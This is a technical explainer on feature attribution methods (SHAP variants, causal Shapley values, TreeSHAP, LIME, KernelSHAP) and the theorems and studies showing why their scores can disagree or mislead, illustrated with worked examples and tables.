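A single baseline is useful when the user wants a particular comparison. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age receives no attribution, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can control.

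### Two features that always agree

The marginal and conditional versions agree when features are independent but can differ sharply when features are correlated. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give an extreme case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Two features are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the two features' attributions must add up to 1/2.

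Under the conditional version, if x₂ is known to be 1, x₁ must be 1 too. Either feature alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and the other then adds nothing, so each receives 1/4. x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. Under the marginal version, fixing x₂ leaves x₁ random and the average output at 1/2, so all the credit goes to x₁.

To find this out, the marginal version has to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur. This does no harm here, but training only constrains a model on inputs like those in the training data. The three models below give the same outputs on all real data:

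| Model | Marginal attributions to x₁ and x₂ | Conditional attributions to x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x₁x₂ | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3/2 and −1 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Unlike the conditional version, the marginal version can distinguish these models, but only because they behave differently on inputs that never occur in normal data. That behaviour may matter to someone looking for faults. For example, if the features come from two sensors that normally agree, they stop agreeing when one breaks. If the second sensor gets stuck at 0 while the first reads 1, the three models return 1, 0 and 3.

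In other cases the artificial inputs are nonsense. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a child too young to drive who holds a driving licence. The model's output for such a person may be arbitrary, but it still enters the average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues) describes how Slack and others exploited this weakness. They built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on artificial ones, so that the explanations make the models look fair.

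### The dispute over the value function

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages but estimate those averages by assuming that the features are independent, which produces marginal averages. Later researchers disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation needed correcting.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, keep the definition of v(S) as a conditional average. They argue that v(S) should be close to the model's prediction for a person when we know only the features in S, and the conditional average is the best such guess by squared error. They warn that assuming the features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and they extend KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, to handle dependent features.

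Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average, which SHAP uses to approximate the conditional average, is the correct quantity, so better estimates of the conditional average would make SHAP worse. They distinguish a real-world quantity, such as a person's income, from the number someone enters into the program. Real incomes may be correlated with real debts, but changing the number in the income field does not change the number in the debt field. The output depends causally only on the entered numbers. The effect of setting some of them is therefore the average output with the others drawn from their usual distribution, which is the marginal average.

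Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to the conditional version. If each of an input's values appears nowhere else in the data, knowing any one feature singles out that input. The first feature added then gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. In their test on records of 442 diabetes patients, a linear model used only three of ten features. The conditional version, computed directly from the training data, gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, while the baseline version gave them zero. Treating similar values as equal makes the attributions less sensitive to noise, but they then depend on how similar values must be to count as equal.

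Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a catch-22. The marginal version depends on unrealistic inputs, while the conditional version needs a model of how all the features are related. The conditional version's attributions also depend on which columns count as features. For example, if the output rises by 1 only when both A and B are known, each receives 1/2. Adding a column C that duplicates B raises the conditional attribution to A to 2/3 and gives B and C 1/6 each, even though the model's predictions on real data do not change.

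Rozenfeld sides with the marginal version. In a linear model of two standardised features with correlation ρ, the conditional version gives a feature with a coefficient of zero an attribution of ρ/2 times its own value times the other feature's coefficient. But the field has not settled on this view. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the marginal one.

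Much of the disagreement is about what an attribution should explain. Rozenfeld cites a proposal by Chen and colleagues to use the marginal version to explain the model and the conditional version to explore relationships in the data. Someone tracing a failure usually wants to know what the model responded to, so the marginal or baseline version is the better starting point. A conditional score could lead an engineer to repair a sensor that the model never uses. The conditional version is more useful for finding proxies. If a lender's model uses postcodes correlated with ethnicity but not ethnicity itself, a conditional analysis that includes ethnicity can reveal the connection.

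Neither choice guarantees a sensible ranking of features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as irrelevant if it appears in none of the irreducible rules that explain a prediction. It proves that, for Boolean functions of any number of variables, irrelevant features can receive larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

Even mild correlations between features may make SHAP's rankings less accurate. In *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Cickovic and Serafino simulated data with 50 features whose typical correlation was only about 0.2. They fitted four kinds of model and compared the feature rankings from SHAP and three other methods with the true coefficients used to generate the data. Agreement was close to 1 when the features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement over 500 runs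 typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. Part of this drop may reflect differences between what the models learned and the process that generated the data, rather than errors in the explanations.

### Adding a causal graph

A correlation between two features does not show which one causes the other, so in several variants the user supplies this information as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

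*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) can keep every order but changes the value function, filling in the missing features as they would be if someone had intervened in the real world to set the present ones to their values. Setting a feature then changes its effects but not its causes, so a feature receives credit for both its direct and indirect influence.

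The model that returns x₁ shows how much depends on the direction of the arrow. With two features that always agree and the input (1, 1), the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are:

| Method | If x₁ causes x₂ | If x₂ causes x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/2 and 0 | 1/2 and 0 |
| Conditional | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| Asymmetric | 1/2 and 0 | 0 and 1/2 |
| Causal, all orders | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

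If x₂ causes x₁, both causal methods give credit to x₂ although the model never uses it. This can help in a diagnosis, because a bad reading may originate upstream of the feature that the model uses. Rozenfeld's main objection to the conditional version is that, in effect, it assumes that each feature causes the other and takes the average. In the table, averaging the two asymmetric results gives 1/4 for each feature, which matches the conditional result.

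Other methods assign credit to the arrows in the causal graph. Shapley Flow (2020) was an early example. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose another, DAG-SHAP, in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*. In their running example, X₂ equals X₁ plus a component of its own, and the model uses both features. They object that the asymmetric method always adds X₁ first, so X₁ gets no credit for what it contributes in combination with X₂. Shapley Flow misses X₂'s own component because it assumes that only features without causes in the graph make a contribution of their own.

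DAG-SHAP treats each arrow as a player and switches arrows on separately. It aims to credit X₁ for both its direct and indirect influence, and X₂ only for what it adds itself. This resembles the anomaly scores in the first section, which judge each part by how surprising its value is given its inputs. Sun and colleagues prove that DAG-SHAP is the only method with four properties they consider essential, so this uniqueness result too supports the method only if one accepts those properties. The method also needs a causal graph, and Cickovic and Serafino point out that most practical projects do not have one.

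### Computing the values

The exact formula needs the value of every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact computation at about ten features.

The simplest way around this is to sample orders. The program picks a random order, starts from a baseline, switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records each change in the output. One pass through d features takes d + 1 runs of the model and gives one estimate for every feature. The program averages these estimates over many orders. For the marginal version, it also draws a new baseline from the data for each order.

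This still takes a lot of computation for images. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs about 10,000 runs for a single ordering of the pixels, far more than integrated gradients needs in total. Treating patches of the image as features reduces the computation. van Batenburg illustrates this with a photograph divided into four patches, which have only 16 subsets.

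Checking completeness does not detect sampling error, because the recorded changes add up to the correct total in every order. In the minimum example, a single order gives either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to 1, but the correct values are 1/2 each. The standard error in this example is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. A better check is to repeat the calculation with new random orders and see how much the results change.

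Decision trees allow a much faster exact method. A tree applies a series of tests to individual features, such as whether the temperature is above 80, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Many popular models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Because of additivity, a program can calculate the Shapley values for each leaf separately and add the results.

For a given leaf and baseline, only the features tested on the path to that leaf can matter. Suppose an input reaches the leaf only if p particular features have their actual values and q others have their baseline values. If the leaf's output is w, each of the p features receives w × (p − 1)! × q! / (p + q)!, and each of the q features receives −w × p! × (q − 1)! / (p + q)!. The program therefore doesn't have to go through subsets of features. For example, if a leaf with output 1 requires a temperature above 80 and a pressure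 above 5, and the input meets both conditions while the baseline meets neither, then p is 2, q is 0 and each feature receives 1/2. The calculation for this leaf doesn't depend on how many other features the model has. Averaging over baselines from the data gives the marginal version.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents SHAP values for trees as an improvement on the earlier Saabas method, which violates consistency. The Saabas method credits the feature tested at each split with the resulting change in the average output, so it considers features only in the order the tree tests them. Suppose a tree returns 1 if A and B are both true and 0 otherwise, each is true half the time independently, and the tree tests A first. When both are true, the average output rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after the first split and to 1 after the second. The Saabas method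 therefore gives A 0.25 and B 0.5, although they play identical roles. The Shapley values are 0.375 each.

TreeSHAP can refer to calculations that use different value functions. The original algorithm filled in missing features using the number of training examples that reached each leaf. Kumar and colleagues classify this algorithm as conditional, but Aas and colleagues found that it could estimate the conditional values very inaccurately when features are dependent. Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi that it assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". According to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), TreeSHAP implements the marginal version. SHAP values for the same trees and input can therefore differ even when both calculations are exact.

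## LIME, and why methods disagree

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the results. It doesn't need the gradients that integrated gradients uses or the tree structure that makes TreeSHAP fast, so it works with any model whose outputs the user can obtain.

### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

For a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues has five steps:

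1. Choose features that a person can read. In text these are words, each either present or absent. In images they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, or superpixels. The classifier's own inputs may be quite different, such as numerical representations of words.
2. Make altered copies of the input by deleting random sets of words (or greying out random patches).
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its output, such as the probability of "Atheism".
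4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the presence or absence of a few features. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The last two steps amount to finding the linear model g that minimises:

Σ πₓ(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is an altered copy of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which features the copy keeps. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between x and z, and the kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and the original version of LIME uses it to rule out any model with more than K nonzero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly takes too long, so LIME selects them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero,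 and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", the presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain why. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that fits it well.

The function min(x₁, x₂) from the previous section shows what a linear fit can miss. The input is (1, 3), and switching a feature off sets it to 0. With equal weights on the four possible cases, the best fit has coefficients of 1/2 and 1/2 and an intercept of −1/4:

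| Features switched on | Output | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1/4 |
| x₁ only | 0 | 1/4 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 |

The fitted value for the actual input is 3/4, although the model's output is 1. The coefficients add up to 1, the total change in output, but only because the weights are equal. If the weight halves for each feature switched off, the coefficients become 2/3 each and add up to 4/3. LIME therefore doesn't guarantee completeness, so its coefficients can't be read as shares of the total change.

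### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression produces Shapley values if one changes the weights and drops the penalty. In their version, KernelSHAP, a copy that keeps k of the M features has this weight:

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. When k is 0 or M, the weight is infinite and the fit must be exact, so the intercept must equal the output with every feature off, and the coefficients must add up to the total change in output. In the example, the intercept is 0 and the coefficients add up to 1. The other two cases have equal weights and outputs of 0, so the best fit is 1/2 for each feature, which matches the Shapley values.

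With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a copy of the input that keeps one, two or three of them a weight of 1/4, 1/8 or 1/4 respectively. A copy that keeps one feature therefore counts as much as a copy that keeps three. LIME gives high weight only to nearly intact copies, so its coefficients mostly describe the model's behaviour close to the input.

### The effect of kernel width

The user chooses how narrow the kernel is. Suppose that in the minimum example each missing feature multiplies a copy's weight by r. Both coefficients are then 1/(1 + r), which rises from 1/2 with equal weights towards 1 as r approaches 0. Ablating one feature at a time also gives each feature a score of 1, since removing either lowers the output from 1 to 0. A very narrow kernel therefore makes LIME behave like ablation and miss redundant causes. For example, if either of two modules is enough to set off an alarm,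 both coefficients are r/(1 + r), which approaches 0 as r does.

For numerical tables, LIME's standard software divides each column into four bins and records whether a sample falls in the same bin as the input. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyzed a slightly simplified version on linear models. They found that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so unused features receive zero apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight unused features, LIME gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient vanished.

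This can happen because each coefficient compares the average output for samples inside the bin with the average for samples outside it. Suppose the output rises steadily with temperature, and the input's temperature falls in a bin from 18 to 22 degrees. The samples inside the bin might average 20 degrees, and the colder and hotter samples outside it might together also average 20. The two average outputs are then equal and the coefficient is zero, even though the output depends on temperature throughout. Changing the kernel width changes the samples' weights, which shifts these averages. Someone looking for a bug could see a coefficient of zero and wrongly rule out the feature.

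*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a follow-up on the standard software, found that two inputs in the same bins receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, but moving an input across a bin's edge can change its explanation completely. For models based on decision trees, the paper also found artefacts that could mislead users.

### The effect of random sampling

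On images, the weights are a cause of sampling noise, although Ribeiro and colleagues expected them to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) used LIME to explain one image twice, with different random seeds and 16,384 samples. The similarity of the two explanations was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The default kernel width for images is 0.25. For an image with 20 patches, this gives a copy with one patch missing a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a typical copy, with half its patches missing, a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about one random copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19 patches, so a run of 16,384 copies will usually contain none. With such small weights, the samples barely affect the regression, and the software's penalty on large coefficients pushes all the coefficients towards zero. Tan and colleagues instead draw most copies close to the original,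 which converges to the same answer with far fewer samples.

LIME can be much steadier on tabular data. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly explained 120 predictions from a model of people's incomes. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP, although the two methods had different computing budgets. LIME's linear model still fitted poorly, with a median R² of 0.545, so it accounted for only about half of the weighted variation in the output. More samples would make the coefficients steadier, but a linear model would still fit a curved function poorly.

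KernelSHAP's feature rankings can also vary between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports five runs on each input for one type of neural network. The feature with the largest average attribution came first in about 96–97% of runs on two datasets, but in only 70.2% on a third. A better way of choosing the background data raised that figure to 80.3%.

### How often methods disagree

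Different methods can disagree even when each gives stable results. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. Most looked at the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods.

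Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The results ranged from close agreement to none:

| Data | Methods compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, 7 features | All 15 pairs | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions |
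| News articles, top 11 words | All 15 pairs | For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank |
| Photographs, by patch | LIME and KernelSHAP | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, by pixel | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

Sampling noise probably explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized or used far more samples than recommended.

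They also showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and the gradient multiplied by the input 7.0% of the time. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory or was newer (33%), because its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or because LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Intuition is a poor guide for debugging, because a faulty model may rely on features that nobody expects. For the newsgroup classifier, an explanation that highlighted religious words would have looked more sensible than one that highlighted "Posting", but it would have hidden the problem.

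### Errors and different questions

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that all six of these methods, along with two others, fit a linear model to the original model. They differ in the inputs they fit it on and in what they match. LIME and KernelSHAP match the model's outputs on copies of the input with features switched off. Integrated gradients matches the model's gradients on scaled-down copies of the whole input, and SmoothGrad matches them on noisy copies.

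A straight line cannot follow a curved function everywhere. Han and colleagues prove that if an explanation fits well in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its worst error is at least as large as that of the best linear approximation to the whole function. No method can therefore be best until someone has chosen the neighbourhood. In the minimum example, four methods give four different answers without any mistake in the calculations:

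| Method | x₁ | x₂ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | Effect of each feature as both rise together |
| KernelSHAP | 1/2 | 1/2 | Average effect of switching a feature on, over both orders |
| LIME, weight halved per missing feature | 2/3 | 2/3 | Slopes of the best linear fit near the input |
| Ablation | 1 | 1 | Drop in output when only that feature is switched off |

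Other disagreements come from differences in units. For the model 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 10), the gradient ranks x₁ first, because x₁ has a slope of 2 and x₂ has a slope of 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline ranks x₂ first, because x₂ contributes 10 to the output and x₁ contributes 2. This fits what Krishna and colleagues found in their tabular data, where the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

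Completeness may also contribute to the disagreement. When Patel rounded everyone's age to one of three values before it reached the income model, KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by 59 times its run-to-run noise, while LIME's changed by about 3 times its own. This may be because SHAP has to divide any change in the output among the features, while LIME's intercept can absorb it. Patel's experiment could not rule out other explanations.

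The choice of method can affect whether a model appears to have improved. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes training language models to make their explanations more consistent with their answers, using attributions to measure consistency. Gains from training with LIME largely did not carry over when consistency was measured with integrated gradients, and vice versa. Different formulas do not always give different results, though. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that for smooth models, LIME's score for a patch resembles the sum of the integrated gradients of its pixels.

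Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, distinguish unstable explanations, where one method gives conflicting explanations, from incompatible ones, where different methods conflict even though each may be faithful to the model. If two runs with the same input and settings differ, at least one contains sampling error, which more samples will reduce. A LIME model that fits poorly also describes the original model badly, however stable it is. But explanations that differ because they use different baselines, value functions or neighbourhoods are answers to different questions. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and how they treat interactions between features.

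To separate these causes, a user can first repeat each calculation with new random seeds, then give every method the same baseline, features and output. If the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, integrated gradients, Shapley values, ablation and LIME (with on/off features and no penalty) must then all give the same scores. Any remaining disagreement is evidence that the features interact, which is useful to know when looking for a bug.

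Methods can agree and still be wrong. In the false alarm from the first section, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME all identified the wrong module. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, treats agreement as a sign that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, but not as proof that the relationship is correct or causal. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations.

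## What can be inferred from an attribution score

People can draw wrong conclusions from a correctly calculated attribution score if they read it as a prediction about the model, as they usually do. Raising a feature with a large positive score may not raise the output, and the model may still use a feature whose score is near zero.

Liu and colleagues studied which eligibility criteria for clinical trials affect a measure of patient survival, and concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this study as an example and proves that, for flexible models, inferences of this kind are not guaranteed to be better than guessing.

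### Same score, different behaviour

Suppose a model has a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Any method that satisfies completeness must give x an attribution equal to the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Here are four such models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4x up to 0.5, then 2 − 2(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
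| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −x up to 0.5, then x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The top two models receive the same attribution, but increasing the output means raising x in one and lowering it in the other. If x rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of the model that returns x rises to 1.1, while the other model's output falls to 0.8. Integrated gradients returns 1 for both because it averages the slopes along the path, and the other model's slopes of 4 and −2 average to 1. SHAP, ablation and LIME with on/off features (and no penalty) also return 1 because they compare only the two endpoints.

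The attribution of x is 1 in the third model, where small changes to x don't affect the output, and 0 in the fourth, where the output rises and falls with x. All four attributions correctly describe the change in output between the baseline and the input, but they don't describe how the output responds to small changes near the input.

### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an attribution as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model's output responds when one feature moves a short distance from its current value, such as that the output rises or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution and decides whether to reject the first hypothesis, using a rule that may be partly random.

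Specificity is the test's probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is its probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects the first hypothesis 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. By the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear attribution, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can achieve a sum above 1.

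The top two models in the table show why. Both have an attribution of 1, so a user who rejects "it rises" with probability p when the attribution is 1 will do so for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is nearly always true when the baseline is a black image or the training data. The second is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave as either hypothesis describes near the input and continue in linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, since every ReLU network is piecewise linear.

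The proof shows that any score is compatible with any local behaviour. Given a score and a behaviour, it constructs a model that depends on one feature and has that behaviour near the input. Further away, where the baseline lies, it raises or lowers the model's output so that the average over the baseline equals the output at the input minus the chosen score. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal that score. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because it requires a feature's attribution to stay the same when its effect is added to the effects of others.

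This result goes further than the one from Han and colleagues in the previous section, which shows that every explanation fits badly in some neighbourhood. Here the failure can occur in the neighbourhood of the input that the user is explaining.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient can always be used to determine whether the output is sensitive to a feature, while complete and linear methods may do no better than guessing. Saturation still makes the gradient a poor guide to larger changes.

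The problem also occurs in models that weren't specially constructed to show it. In the family ax² − x, with an input of 1 and a baseline spread evenly between −1.5 and 1.5, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.25a − 1. Their signs differ whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, in which the sign of the attribution is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models.

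### Tests on trained networks

Trained networks might still be easier to explain than the theorem allows for. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). They then explained 20 test examples per network.

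Bilodeau and colleagues used the attributions for two tasks. In the recourse task, the user judges whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would. In the spurious-feature task, the user judges whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the correct answers, the researchers ran each network on 20 copies of the example, moving the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction.

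SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to its average. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

The tasks favoured the local methods because both tasks were about small changes. The version of LIME in these experiments sampled points close to the input instead of switching features off, so it worked much like a smoothed gradient. Its success is little evidence of how well the on/off version works, which cannot distinguish the top two models in the table. The image tests were demanding because they treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually look at whole regions of an attribution map.

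### When a score is informative

The theorem rules out a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that attributions are usually wrong. A user who knows more about the model can still draw reliable conclusions from them. If the model is linear, for example, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. Weaker knowledge can also be enough. Suppose that the slope of a one-feature model never varies by more than 0.5 between the baseline and the input. An attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 means that the average slope is 1, so the slope at the input must be between 0.5 and 1.5.

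*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with all the models that the user considers possible and that make the observed prediction. It calls an explanation informative if the explanation narrows these down to a less complex set, where complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random noise. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow trees. The plain gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general, because a function's slope at one point does not restrict its values a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative when slopes and curvature are known to be low.

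Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties of their models or provide explanations that they have shown to hold across a whole region, neither of which a list of scores gives the user.

Another option is to skip the attribution and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that random queries can detect sensitivity to a feature if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose that the output can't change faster than the input, and that it changes by 1% somewhere within a 5% range of the feature. It must then differ from its original value over at least a fifth of that range, so each random query has at least a 20% chance of detecting the change, and twelve queries will find it at least 93% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and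 colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of such sensitivities, without false alarms.

Someone diagnosing a failure often needs far fewer queries. If they know what a suspect reading should have been, the correction test from the first section takes a single run of the model. If the corrected input is the baseline, an attribution gives the same result, because only one feature differs and it receives the whole change in output. The theorem doesn't rule out this use, since the question is about the model's output at the baseline, not its behavior near the input.

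### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Many people use attributions to rank features by their importance to a model as a whole, for example by averaging the absolute SHAP values over a dataset. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no such ranking can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if one feature has a larger attribution than another in a given model, it ranks higher.
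- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

The proof depends on the Rashomon property, which holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to any model that relies more on the lower-ranked feature.

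If two features carry the same information, small random differences in training decide which one the model uses. Caraker and colleagues prove that, if the training procedure treats the two symmetrically, each is equally likely to rank higher, so two independently trained models disagree about the order half the time. For a pair of features in a breast cancer dataset, the rate of disagreement was 48%. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings, and the true figure is probably higher because the survey had limited statistical power.

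The type of model affects how unevenly attribution is split between correlated features. Lasso regression tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and discard the rest. A random forest averages many independently built trees, and the features' shares become more equal as the number of trees grows. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of those before it, so the feature used first keeps an advantage. An idealised calculation gives that feature 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of its partner, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times at ρ = 0.9. In simulations that counted how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3, so the formula can greatly overstate the effect.

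Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, averages SHAP values over independently trained models and reports a tie when it can't separate two features. With 25 or more models, fewer than 1% of comparisons changed direction.

Averaging attribution scores over retrained models helps show which features tend to matter for a task, but it can mislead someone investigating one deployed model. Suppose two sensors normally agree, the deployed model happens to rely on only one of them, and that sensor breaks. SHAP values for the deployed model can show which sensor it uses. An average over 25 retrained models would show the two sensors tied, which is true of the training procedure but hides the deployed model's reliance on the broken sensor.

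### Large scores for irrelevant features

As mentioned earlier, Shapley values can also rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, show that relevant features can even receive a value of zero. Both happen at once in a small example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model has two features and these outputs:

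| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Since x₁ = 1 guarantees this output by itself, x₂ is irrelevant. But if all four input combinations are equally likely, x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has a Shapley value of 1/4.

The average output is 3/4. Fixing x₁ first raises it to 1, a gain of 1/4. Fixing x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and fixing x₁ afterwards lowers it to 1, a loss of 1/4. The two effects of x₁ cancel out, so its Shapley value is 0. Fixing x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. Changing the baseline does not necessarily solve the problem. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley values are 1/2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the irrelevant feature, x₂, still ranks first.

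Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked every input to all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input in 61.7% of the functions, and in about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1.9% of the functions and 0.16% of the pairs. The survey gave every function equal weight, so these figures may not reflect how often the problem occurs in trained models. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to regression models with a limit on how fast their output can change.

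Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. Létoffé and colleagues locate the flaw more narrowly, in the value function that SHAP uses, and propose one based on whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. In the simplest version, a set has a value of 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. In the example, this gives x₁ a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ a Shapley value of 0.

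The standard score for x₂ reflects its large effect on the output whenever x₁ is 0. Whether that effect should count depends on the purpose. If an output of 1 is wrong, changing x₂ alone can never correct it, so an engineer who started with the highest-scoring input would waste time.

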